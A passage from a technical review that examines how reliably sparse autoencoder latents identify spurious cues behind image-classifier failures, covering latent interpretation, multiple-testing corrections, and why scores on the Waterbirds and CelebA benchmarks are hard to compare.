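Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) report much greater damage in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to remove gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces while keeping hair colour. Zeroing the selected latents roughly halved their measure of gender imbalance in image searches, from 0.114 to 0.061, but the AUROC for hair colour in the worst group fell from 0.755 to 0.528, hardly better than guessing. A gentler projection kept the AUROC at 0.752 and lowered the imbalance to 0.079.

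A suppression test with this effect would provide little evidence about whether gender had caused the hair-colour errors, because the edit also removed much of the information about hair. Part of the damage may have come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from switching latents off. The comparison doesn't include a reconstruction with every latent left on, so the two effects can't be separated.

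Bărbălau and colleagues also warn that reducing one bias may amplify another, as Li and colleagues found when they retrained networks. Suppression involves no retraining, but it can expose a second cue that the first had been cancelling. For example, if a photo shows a waterbird on a lake in front of a forest, the bill might add 0.5 to the waterbird score, the water add 1.0 and the forest subtract 1.2. The total is +0.3, so the prediction is correct. Switching off the water latent lowers the total to −0.7, and the classifier calls the bird a landbird because the forest now outweighs the bill.

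## Whether a latent means what its top images suggest

Suppressing a latent can show that a classifier's prediction depends on it. Calling that latent "water" is a separate claim, usually based on the few images that activate it most. If the latent also responds to blue sky, an engineer could collect hundreds of photographs of birds on lakes and fix only part of the problem.

### One latent, several properties

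When two properties usually appear together in the training images, one latent may respond to both. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found such a case by comparing latents with the object labels in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The top images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball, so the latent probably responds to tennis.

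In CUB, the source of the Waterbirds bird cut-outs, Klotz and colleagues matched a group of latents to the label "orange upperparts", but three of the four top images showed birds that were orange underneath. The latents encoded the colour but not its location.

Looking at more of a latent's top images doesn't always help identify what it responds to. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two latents that fire on nearly the same images and regions, although one responds to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density.

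### Decoding a changed latent into a picture

To separate such latents, Gu and colleagues change one latent and look at the resulting picture. If $z$ is a patch vector, $h_j$ the latent's activation and $d_j$ its direction, the edited vector is

$$z' = z + (\gamma - 1)\, h_j\, d_j$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent and setting it to 2 doubles it. The edit adds only the resulting change to the original vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the edit. A separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from patch vectors, then turns the edited vectors into an image. For one latent, the top images suggested pale tail feathers, a tail posture or a bird in flight. Raising the latent turned the tail white, which suggests that it represents the colour.

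The researchers tested whether such pictures help a reader predict a latent's behaviour. They sampled 1,000 latents. For each, they chose five pairs of similar test images in which one image activated the latent much more than the other. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the more strongly activating image, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows its accuracy for SAEs trained on DINOv3, an image encoder that learns without captions.

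| Evidence about the latent | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| top images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| all three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The first row is worrying because most audits report a short description. On birds and cars, the short description was only 9 to 13 points better than guessing. Adding images with low activations helped more than adding edited pictures, and takes much less work.

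However, the benchmark left out latents with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it provides little evidence about latents for water or bamboo, which may be easier to interpret. The edits are also unreliable. When the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the encoder, the latent's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so a visible change may not be what the latent responds to.

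### One property, several latents

A dictionary can also split water into separate latents for seas, lakes and rivers. Suppose in the earlier made-up example, with error rates of 30% on water and 2% on land, three latents each fire on a third of the water images and on no land images. The error rate is 30% on images where a given latent fires and 13% on the rest, because the rest still include two-thirds of the water images. The apparent gap is 17 points instead of 28, even though each latent detects its kind of water perfectly. Counting an image as "water" if any of the three latents fires restores the full gap.

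Klotz and colleagues build such groups automatically when labels are available. They treat each latent as on or off and pick the one whose pattern best matches the label. They then set aside the labelled images it covers, pick the latent that best matches the rest, and repeat until another latent no longer improves the match. Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent for all four types of SAE they tried. When groups could contain up to 20 latents, half of CUB's 312 attributes needed five or fewer.

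A general latent can also fail to activate on images where a more specific one activates instead. For example, a water latent might not activate on pictures of swans because a swan latent already represents the lake. Some properties have no main latent, which may have been the case for gender in the gradient-probe experiment on CelebA.

### Why SAEs break up regions

Some of this splitting comes from the way SAEs are trained. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the usual loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling an image's patches along with their latents leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favor one latent that covers a lake over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

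Real patches depend on their neighbours. In DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, adjacent patches predicted a patch's activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

Mencattini and colleagues therefore split each patch's latent vector into a smooth part $s_i$, estimated from its neighbours, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects. With equal weights for all neighbouring pairs $i \sim j$, they add this term to the loss:

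$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j} \big(\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2\big) + \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert^2\Big]$$

The term is small when neighbouring patches have similar smooth parts and different local parts. The last sum keeps the local parts from growing without limit, and μ sets the strength of the whole term.

On artificial data with known concepts, the new top-k SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary one in all 300 settings. On the annotated scenes of ADE20K, the researchers found the best latent for each labelled class and divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. This ratio averaged 57.5% for the ordinary SAE and 65.4% for the new one. The assumption that patches are independent therefore explains some of the fragmentation, but the best single latent scores well below a trained classifier.

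The new SAE's reconstruction is worse, especially for fine detail. It explained 0.11 less of the variance for the coarsest patterns across patches and 0.37 less for the finest. It might work for lakes and forests but lose thin lines of text, such as the watermark on ImageNet's carton images.

### Weak activations and missing latents

A latent's top images are the ones that activate it most strongly, while an error-rate comparison uses every image above a threshold. Suppose a latent fires on 400 landbirds, and its 50 strongest images all show lakes. Of the other 350, half show lakes and half show blue sky over land. If the error rates are again 30% on water and 2% on land, the classifier gets about 71 of the 400 wrong, or 18%. Someone who had looked only at the top images would report 18% as the error rate on water, when the true figure is 30%. Looking at random images from several activation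 levels, including just above the threshold, would show that the latent also fires on blue sky.

Some cues have no latent. Klotz and colleagues' method matched latents to "purple underparts", but none of the four top images showed a bird with them. They attribute this to the colour's rarity among CUB birds, which made the SAE unlikely to learn it. All their SAEs also matched the labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings, so the encoder represents properties that the latents don't isolate. A linear classifier trained on a few labelled examples is therefore a better test for a suspected rare cue than searching the dictionary for a similar latent.

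### Testing latents with edited photographs

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labeled thing, as balls do with tennis. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in only one property. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images, which differ in properties such as whether the breast is solid or spotted, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes with and without an object.

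Their score is the average change in the latents for the added property minus the average change in those for the removed one. Suppose 100 edits turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" latents switch on in 40 edits and off in 5, an average change of +0.35. The "solid" latents switch off in 30 and on in 5, an average change of −0.25, so the score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as they should. The monosemanticity score, a common measure of whether each latent has a single meaning, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

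For top-k SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of the CUB birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra latents evidently correlated with the labels without responding to the property itself. This may not hold for dictionaries trained on more data, because CUB is small and some of the larger SAEs overfitted it.

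Latents for properties that an edit should have left unchanged also changed state, in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but a fifth is high for attributing an error to one property. Some of these changes come from the image generator. People rejected about one in ten bird pairs in a blind check of pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

### Predicting activations from a description

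Most cues an auditor looks for have no labels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt a label-free test used on language models. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every patch. A language model reads the captions and activations from five of a latent's ten top images and writes an explanation of the latent. It then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each patch of the other five top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

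They ran this on three types of SAE, each with three encoders and three datasets. A matching-pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained.

| Type of SAE | Share of latents active | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| top-k | 20% | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

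Even a correlation of 0.43 means the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation in activation. All 27 SAEs reconstructed the embeddings well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that people can interpret the latents.

These SAEs may be unusually hard to interpret. The first two types are hardly sparse, with half or a fifth of their latents active on a typical patch. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though, since the ReLU SAEs scored higher than the top-k ones. A low score can also come from the captions, which may omit whatever activates the latent. Because the test images are either top images or random ones, the score is weak evidence about moderate activations.

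To check the score against human judgment, the researchers asked 16 people to do the same task with images for two latents, "branches" and "water". People averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. The human and model scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Water was apparently easy to recognize, which is encouraging for Waterbirds, but two latents are too few to validate the score for a whole dictionary.

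### A correctly named latent can stop working

Even a latent that people interpret correctly can fail on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues studied this in language models using probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes built from SAE latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, possibly because the probes relied on spurious latents.

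To check, they took three tasks on which the SAE probes did badly and kept the eight latents that best separated the classes. One language model described each latent, and another ranked them by relevance, with instructions to mark down spurious ones. The researchers then removed latents from the bottom of the list. Going from eight latents to one raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The third task apparently needed all eight latents. (The paper states that its AUROC rose by 0.077 after removal, which contradicts its own conclusion and is presumably a slip.)

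These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data. The latent most relevant to detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. On French translations of the texts, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, which mentioned living rooms, was accurate for English, so removing spurious latents could not have fixed the problem.

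An image latent could fail in the same way. A water latent learned from sunny lakes might miss muddy floodwater. If the good water latent from the made-up example detected only 30% of the water in a new set of photographs instead of 90%, the gap in error rates would shrink from 24 points to 12, and the classifier would seem to have improved.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to images, because translation replaces nearly every word, while a new camera or season usually leaves much of a picture's appearance intact. ConceptScope's latents, for example, still sorted drawings usefully. The pruning experiment also covered only three tasks, and the automatic descriptions behind it can be wrong. In another of the study's tasks, a latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was about the names of researchers and authors. Latents still need rechecking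 on labelled images whenever the source of the images changes.

### About 490 latents by chance

So far, the latent has at least been related to the errors. In a large dictionary, that relation can itself be an accident. Suppose a researcher compares the classifier's error rate on images where a latent fires with its rate elsewhere, and accepts differences that chance would produce only 1% of the time. FailSAE's dictionary has 49,152 latents. If none of them were related to the errors, the expected number of false findings would still be

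$$0.01 \times 49{,}152 \approx 490$$

A researcher who picked the most striking ones and looked at their top images could probably find a story for several of them.

The real number may be lower, since latents that never fire on the audit set cannot pass. If only 3,103 are usable, as in ConceptScope, the expected number is 31. That expected number is the same whether or not the latents are independent, but related latents tend to pass together. If the misclassified images happen to include too many dogs, dozens of dog latents could pass.

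Klotz and colleagues measured a similar effect in an untrained SAE with random weights. Its latents matched labels increasingly well as the SAE was enlarged from 128 to 4,096 latents. They subtract the untrained SAE's score, as a baseline, from the scores of trained SAEs.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01 / 49,152, or about 0.0000002. A common cue such as water easily meets this stricter threshold. In the made-up example, chance would almost never produce the good water latent's gap of 24 points over 933 images.

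A rare cue may not pass the corrected threshold. Suppose the classifier usually misclassifies 5% of a class, but misclassifies 6 of the 20 images on which a watermark latent fires. The probability of at least six errors by chance is about 0.00033, which is far above the threshold. If all 49,152 latents fired on 20 images each, about 16 would have at least six errors by chance, so a real problem with six times the usual error rate would be hard to distinguish from them.

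The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the latents a researcher accepts. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ the tolerated share. It then accepts the first $k$ latents. With $q$ = 10%, the watermark latent would pass if about 160 latents had probabilities as small as its own, since chance would account for only about 16 of them.

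A second held-out set is usually the better choice for rare cues. The researcher uses the first set only to make a shortlist, say of the 25 strongest latents, and tests those on new images. The corrected threshold is then 0.01 / 25 = 0.0004, so six errors in 20 new images would be enough. Most chance findings would fail this second test. The second set has to stay unused until the shortlist is final, because trying one shortlist after another on it would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

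Retraining the SAE from different random starting weights, or seeds, helps test whether a latent is an accident of one training run. A finding is more credible if the new dictionary also contains a latent that fires on the same images. But new seeds don't protect against an unlucky audit set. If the set happens to contain too many misclassified dogs, every dictionary with a dog latent will repeat the false finding. ConceptScope's consistent results across three versions of CLIP are reassuring about its dictionary, but they have the same limitation. A finding therefore needs to be checked on a second set of images as well as with new seeds.

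None of these remedies can tell water from something that always accompanies it, such as the brightness of lake photographs.

### When separating the failures is enough

People who use dictionaries can reply that a latent doesn't need a correct name if it reliably separates the failures from the rest. Even if that name is wrong, the "sports ball" latent would still be useful for diagnosing a classifier that fails on tennis scenes, because it would activate on the right photographs.

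*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some support for this view. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found SAE latents easier to interpret than ordinary neurons in every layer. The researchers then took seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, examined one image from each, and removed one suspicious latent for each class, such as graffiti for freight cars. The network's AUROC for distinguishing images of the class from images with only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, which analyses the class's whole training set, reached an AUROC of 0.917. A rough reading of one image was therefore enough to find a latent that mattered across the class, although the researchers already knew which cue to look for.

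Separation is enough for sending risky images to a person or choosing which photographs to label next, as long as the latent has passed a test on new images and the images still come from the same source. Deciding what to change requires knowing what the latent responds to. An engineer who trusted the name "sports ball" might collect pictures of footballs, which wouldn't help with tennis. A hospital that buys a new scanner also needs to know what the latent responds to, or at least to test it again.

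The reply also weakens the case for using an SAE. If a latent's name doesn't matter, a linear classifier trained to predict the errors may do just as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. They found the same flaw in the dataset using logistic regression on the same activations. An SAE still offers many candidate directions where a linear classifier gives one, but a person can choose among them only by working out what each one means.

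## What the Waterbirds and CelebA scores measure

Domino clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and a classifier's errors. Its Precision@10 on Waterbirds is 90% in Choi and Lim's table for ConceptScope and 53%, on an ordinary network, in Konforti and colleagues' table for CB-SLICE. Yenamandra and colleagues reported 100%. The method is the same each time, so most of this 47-point range must come from how each team set up its test. No method in these tables leads the runner-up on Waterbirds by more than 21 points, so a single ranking of all the published scores would mostly reflect differences in test set-up.

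### Where Domino's 37 points went

Choi and Lim copied Domino's 90% from Marani and colleagues instead of running Domino themselves. They tested ConceptScope on the same data split, the standard test set, in which half of each class is on land and half is on water. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on a different classifier and different images, with fewer clusters.

The classifier probably explains a small part of the gap. Konforti and colleagues used a ResNet-18. When they replaced it with a DenseNet-121 and kept the same images, Domino's score fell from 53% to 42%. The standard deviations over five runs were 9 and 6 points, so some of that drop could be noise.

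The images matter much more. Konforti and colleagues used a set of images in which the conflicting groups are as rare as in the training data. Their main text says this set was resampled from the training images, but their appendix says it was drawn from the official validation and test sets. The counts support the appendix, because the set has 2,722 landbirds on land, which equals the 467 in the official validation set plus the 2,255 in the test set. This is reassuring, since a classifier would make few errors on the images it was trained on.

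The table shows how much the split matters for a hypothetical method that picks ten misclassified images at random from each class. Its figures come from applying the group accuracies of Konforti and colleagues' ordinary network to both sets of images.

| Images | Landbird errors that are on water | Waterbird errors that are on land | Expected Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konforti and colleagues' set | 26 of 42 | 11 of 41 | 44% |
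| standard test set | 379 of 392 | 161 of 186 | 92% |

Changing only the images moves the score by 48 points, more than the whole gap between Domino's 53% and 90%.

The number of clusters also affects the score, because the usual scoring rule matches each known group with the slice that fits it best. Konforti and colleagues chose the number with the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are without taking errors into account. This gave Domino four slices instead of the 25 its designers used. If a method assigned the images of each class to slices at random, the best-matching slice would have the following Precision@10 on average.

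| Random slices per class | Standard test set | Konforti and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 13% |
| 25 | 80% | 23% |
| 36 | 82% | 24% |

Domino shares its slices between the two classes, so chance would raise its score a little less. Even so, 53% with four slices on the skewed images is arguably a better result than 90% on the balanced ones.

All three papers count an image as a hit if it belongs to the known group, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong. But the methods choose their ten images from different pools. Domino ranks correct and misclassified images together, while CB-SLICE uses only misclassified ones. Konforti and colleagues think this difference is a likely reason for CB-SLICE's lead. ConceptScope ranks the images of a class by a latent for the cue, without using the classifier's errors.

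### CelebA is two different tasks

Choi and Lim, like Yenamandra et al., use CelebA to predict whether someone is blond, with gender as the spurious cue. Konforti et al. use it to predict sex, with hair and makeup as the spurious cues. The scores come from different tasks, though they look comparable because blond men are a conflicting group in both.

In the hair task, however, the error is labeling a blond man as not blond, while in the sex task it is labeling him as a woman. The ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for the hair task classified only 41% of blond men correctly. Konforti and colleagues' ordinary network for the sex task classified 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 98.9% of other men.

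That gap of about 3 points is well below the 10 points that Eyuboglu and colleagues required of a failure slice. It amounts to about eight errors among 182 blond men, too few to fill a top ten, so a slice with a perfect score for this group must include men whom the network classified correctly. The bottleneck models fail on blond men, with accuracies of 77% and 70%, so their scores are more meaningful.

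The two tasks also require a dictionary to capture different attributes. An audit of the hair task has to find gender, which may be spread over many facial features, as the gradient-probe experiment suggested. For the sex task, the audit has to find blond hair, which is easier to locate in a picture and had a named latent in at least one CLIP dictionary. A dictionary could easily do well on one task and badly on the other. Suppression results need the same care when compared, since some of those experiments classify gender and others hair colour.

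### What ten images leave out

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed their tests around slices where the network was known to do badly, so they didn't need Precision@10 to measure the error rate. Precision@10 is less informative on a fixed dataset with an arbitrary classifier, because a good water latent would score 100% whether the classifier misclassified 30% of landbirds on water or none.

Precision@10 also doesn't account for recall or slice size. Ten images are less than half a percent of the 2,255 landbirds on water in the standard test set. On Konforti and colleagues' ordinary network, about half of the top ten images in Domino's matched slices belonged to the conflicting groups, but only 5% of the whole slices did. Those groups make up 5% of the entire set, so beyond the first few images these slices were no more useful than a random sample. Someone who looked at the top ten might well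 recognize the problem, but an error rate measured on the whole slice would mostly reflect typical birds.

The top ten images are sometimes more representative. Yenamandra and colleagues found that the precision of FACTS on Waterbirds stayed fairly stable when they counted the top 642 images, which is the number of images of waterbirds on land. On the hardest version of NICO++, where FACTS has a Precision@10 of 62%, they also measured average precision, which covers the whole ranking. The best-matching slices averaged 0.40 for FACTS and 0.24 for Domino.

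False discoveries don't lower the score either. FACTS fits 36 slices per class, or 72 on Waterbirds, but the score depends only on the two that best match the known groups. The other 70 could be meaningless. Yenamandra and colleagues separately scored the sorting of slices by accuracy, and on NICO++ the average precision was 0.97 for FACTS and 0.92 for Domino. This check also depends on the known groups, so a slice that reveals a real but unlabelled failure would count as a mistake. Konforti and colleagues could judge such slices only by looking at them.

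With so much left out, we can learn little from a score of 100% on both benchmarks. CelebA's hair task has one conflicting group, so a single run is scored on ten photographs of men, and the difference between 90% and 100% is one photograph. On Waterbirds, the difference is two images out of 20. FACTS, ViG-Bias and ConceptScope all reach 100% on both datasets in Choi and Lim's table, which shows that each can find a few clear examples of a cue researchers already knew about, but not which would be best at finding a cue that nobody has labelled.

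The CelebA result is at least harder to get by chance than the Waterbirds one. Only 180 of the 2,660 blond people in the CelebA test set are men, so ten picked at random would score about 7% on average. Ten random landbirds from the Waterbirds test set would average 50%.

### Worst-group accuracy after a repair

Another way to judge a diagnosis is to use it to repair the classifier and then measure worst-group accuracy. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* with Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified images. They reused the keywords to name groups of training images. Carnemolla and colleagues follow this procedure in *UNBOX*, as they did for DEXTER, and use the groups for group DRO. They treat the resulting worst-group accuracy as a measure of how good the words are.

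The table uses their figures for methods that supply groups for group DRO, along with ordinary training.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair) |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| Bias-to-Text | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| true group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Because the retraining method is the same, GEORGE's low scores are fairly good evidence that its clusters match the true groups poorly. The other three do about as well as the true labels, and LADDER reached 92.4% on Waterbirds. No method can identify the known groups better than the true labels, so any real advantage over them must come from the retraining or from inferred groups that happen to suit it.

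A method can also repair a classifier without describing what went wrong. JTT trains a network, gives extra weight to the examples that network misclassified, and trains again. It reached 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, beating GEORGE on both.

Two quite different descriptions can get the same score, even with the same repair, because the procedure uses them only to decide which class's words each image resembles more. UNBOX found the word "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. "Branch" is at best a partial description of a bamboo forest, but it was evidently good enough to separate most of the images. An engineer who read it literally might collect pictures of waterbirds on branches, even though the problem is with land backgrounds.

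A good diagnosis can also get a low score because the repair is weak. Suppressing the gradient probe's concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 63.8%, but the network was weak to begin with and its weights never changed. The result therefore provides very little evidence that the probe identified the background less accurately than DEXTER did.

To separate the two, researchers could first report for how many images the inferred group matches the known group. They could then apply the same repair using the inferred groups, the known groups, and random groups of the same sizes.

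### What each method needs and returns

The methods also take different inputs and produce different outputs, which is another reason not to put their scores in one list. In the table, "errors" means that a method uses the audited classifier's mistakes to find or rank its results, and the labels listed are those it needs besides class labels.

| Method | Activations or other evidence | Errors | Cue or concept labels | Output |
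|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP embeddings | yes | none | ranked slices with a phrase |
| FACTS | CLIP embeddings and a deliberately biased network's scores | only to order slices | none | ranked slices for each class |
| Bias-to-Text | captions and CLIP embeddings | yes | none | keywords for each class |
| LADDER | the classifier's features, mapped to CLIP | yes | none | tested hypotheses with error rates |
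| DEXTER | gradients through the classifier | no | none | words for each class |
| UNBOX | the classifier's output probabilities | no | none | words for each class |
| CB-SLICE | a bottleneck's predicted concepts | yes | concepts | slices with correct and incorrect concepts |
| Discover-then-Name | SAE on CLIP | no | none | each latent's contribution to a prediction |
| ConceptScope | SAE on CLIP | no | none | over-represented concepts for each class |
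| Gradient probe | NMF on the classifier's own activations | yes | none, except to choose settings | ranked concepts to suppress |
| FailSAE | SAE on CLIP, which is also the classifier | yes | none | predicted error type for each image |
| Layer-by-layer suppression | SAE on CLIP, which is also the classifier | no | cue | accuracy with latents switched off |

### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment for deciding whether to train a dictionary would compare SAE latents, raw embeddings and clustering on the same classifier's errors. Konforti and colleagues, Choi and Lim, Yenamandra and colleagues, and Carnemolla and colleagues do not report this comparison. Among them, only Choi and Lim have a table that compares an SAE with clustering, and its baseline figures come from another paper. Konforti and colleagues ran every method on the same networks and images, but none of the methods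 used an SAE.

Yenamandra and colleagues kept the mixture model fixed and varied its inputs. Adding SAE latents as another input would have directly tested whether latents help find slices. FailSAE's ablation compares latents with raw embeddings, but only for predicting whether individual answers were wrong, and a good error predictor may not find a slice.

A fair comparison would use one trained classifier and one audit set in which the conflicting groups are rare. Each method would use embeddings from the same encoder and return the same number of slices. One would rank images by single SAE latents, another by directions fitted to the raw embeddings, and another by cluster membership. A random layer as large as the SAE, the control suggested earlier for FailSAE, would show whether what the SAE learned matters or only its number of latents. Researchers would then measure each slice's error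 rate on new images, including correctly classified ones, and report how much of each known group the slices cover and how many slices are not failures.
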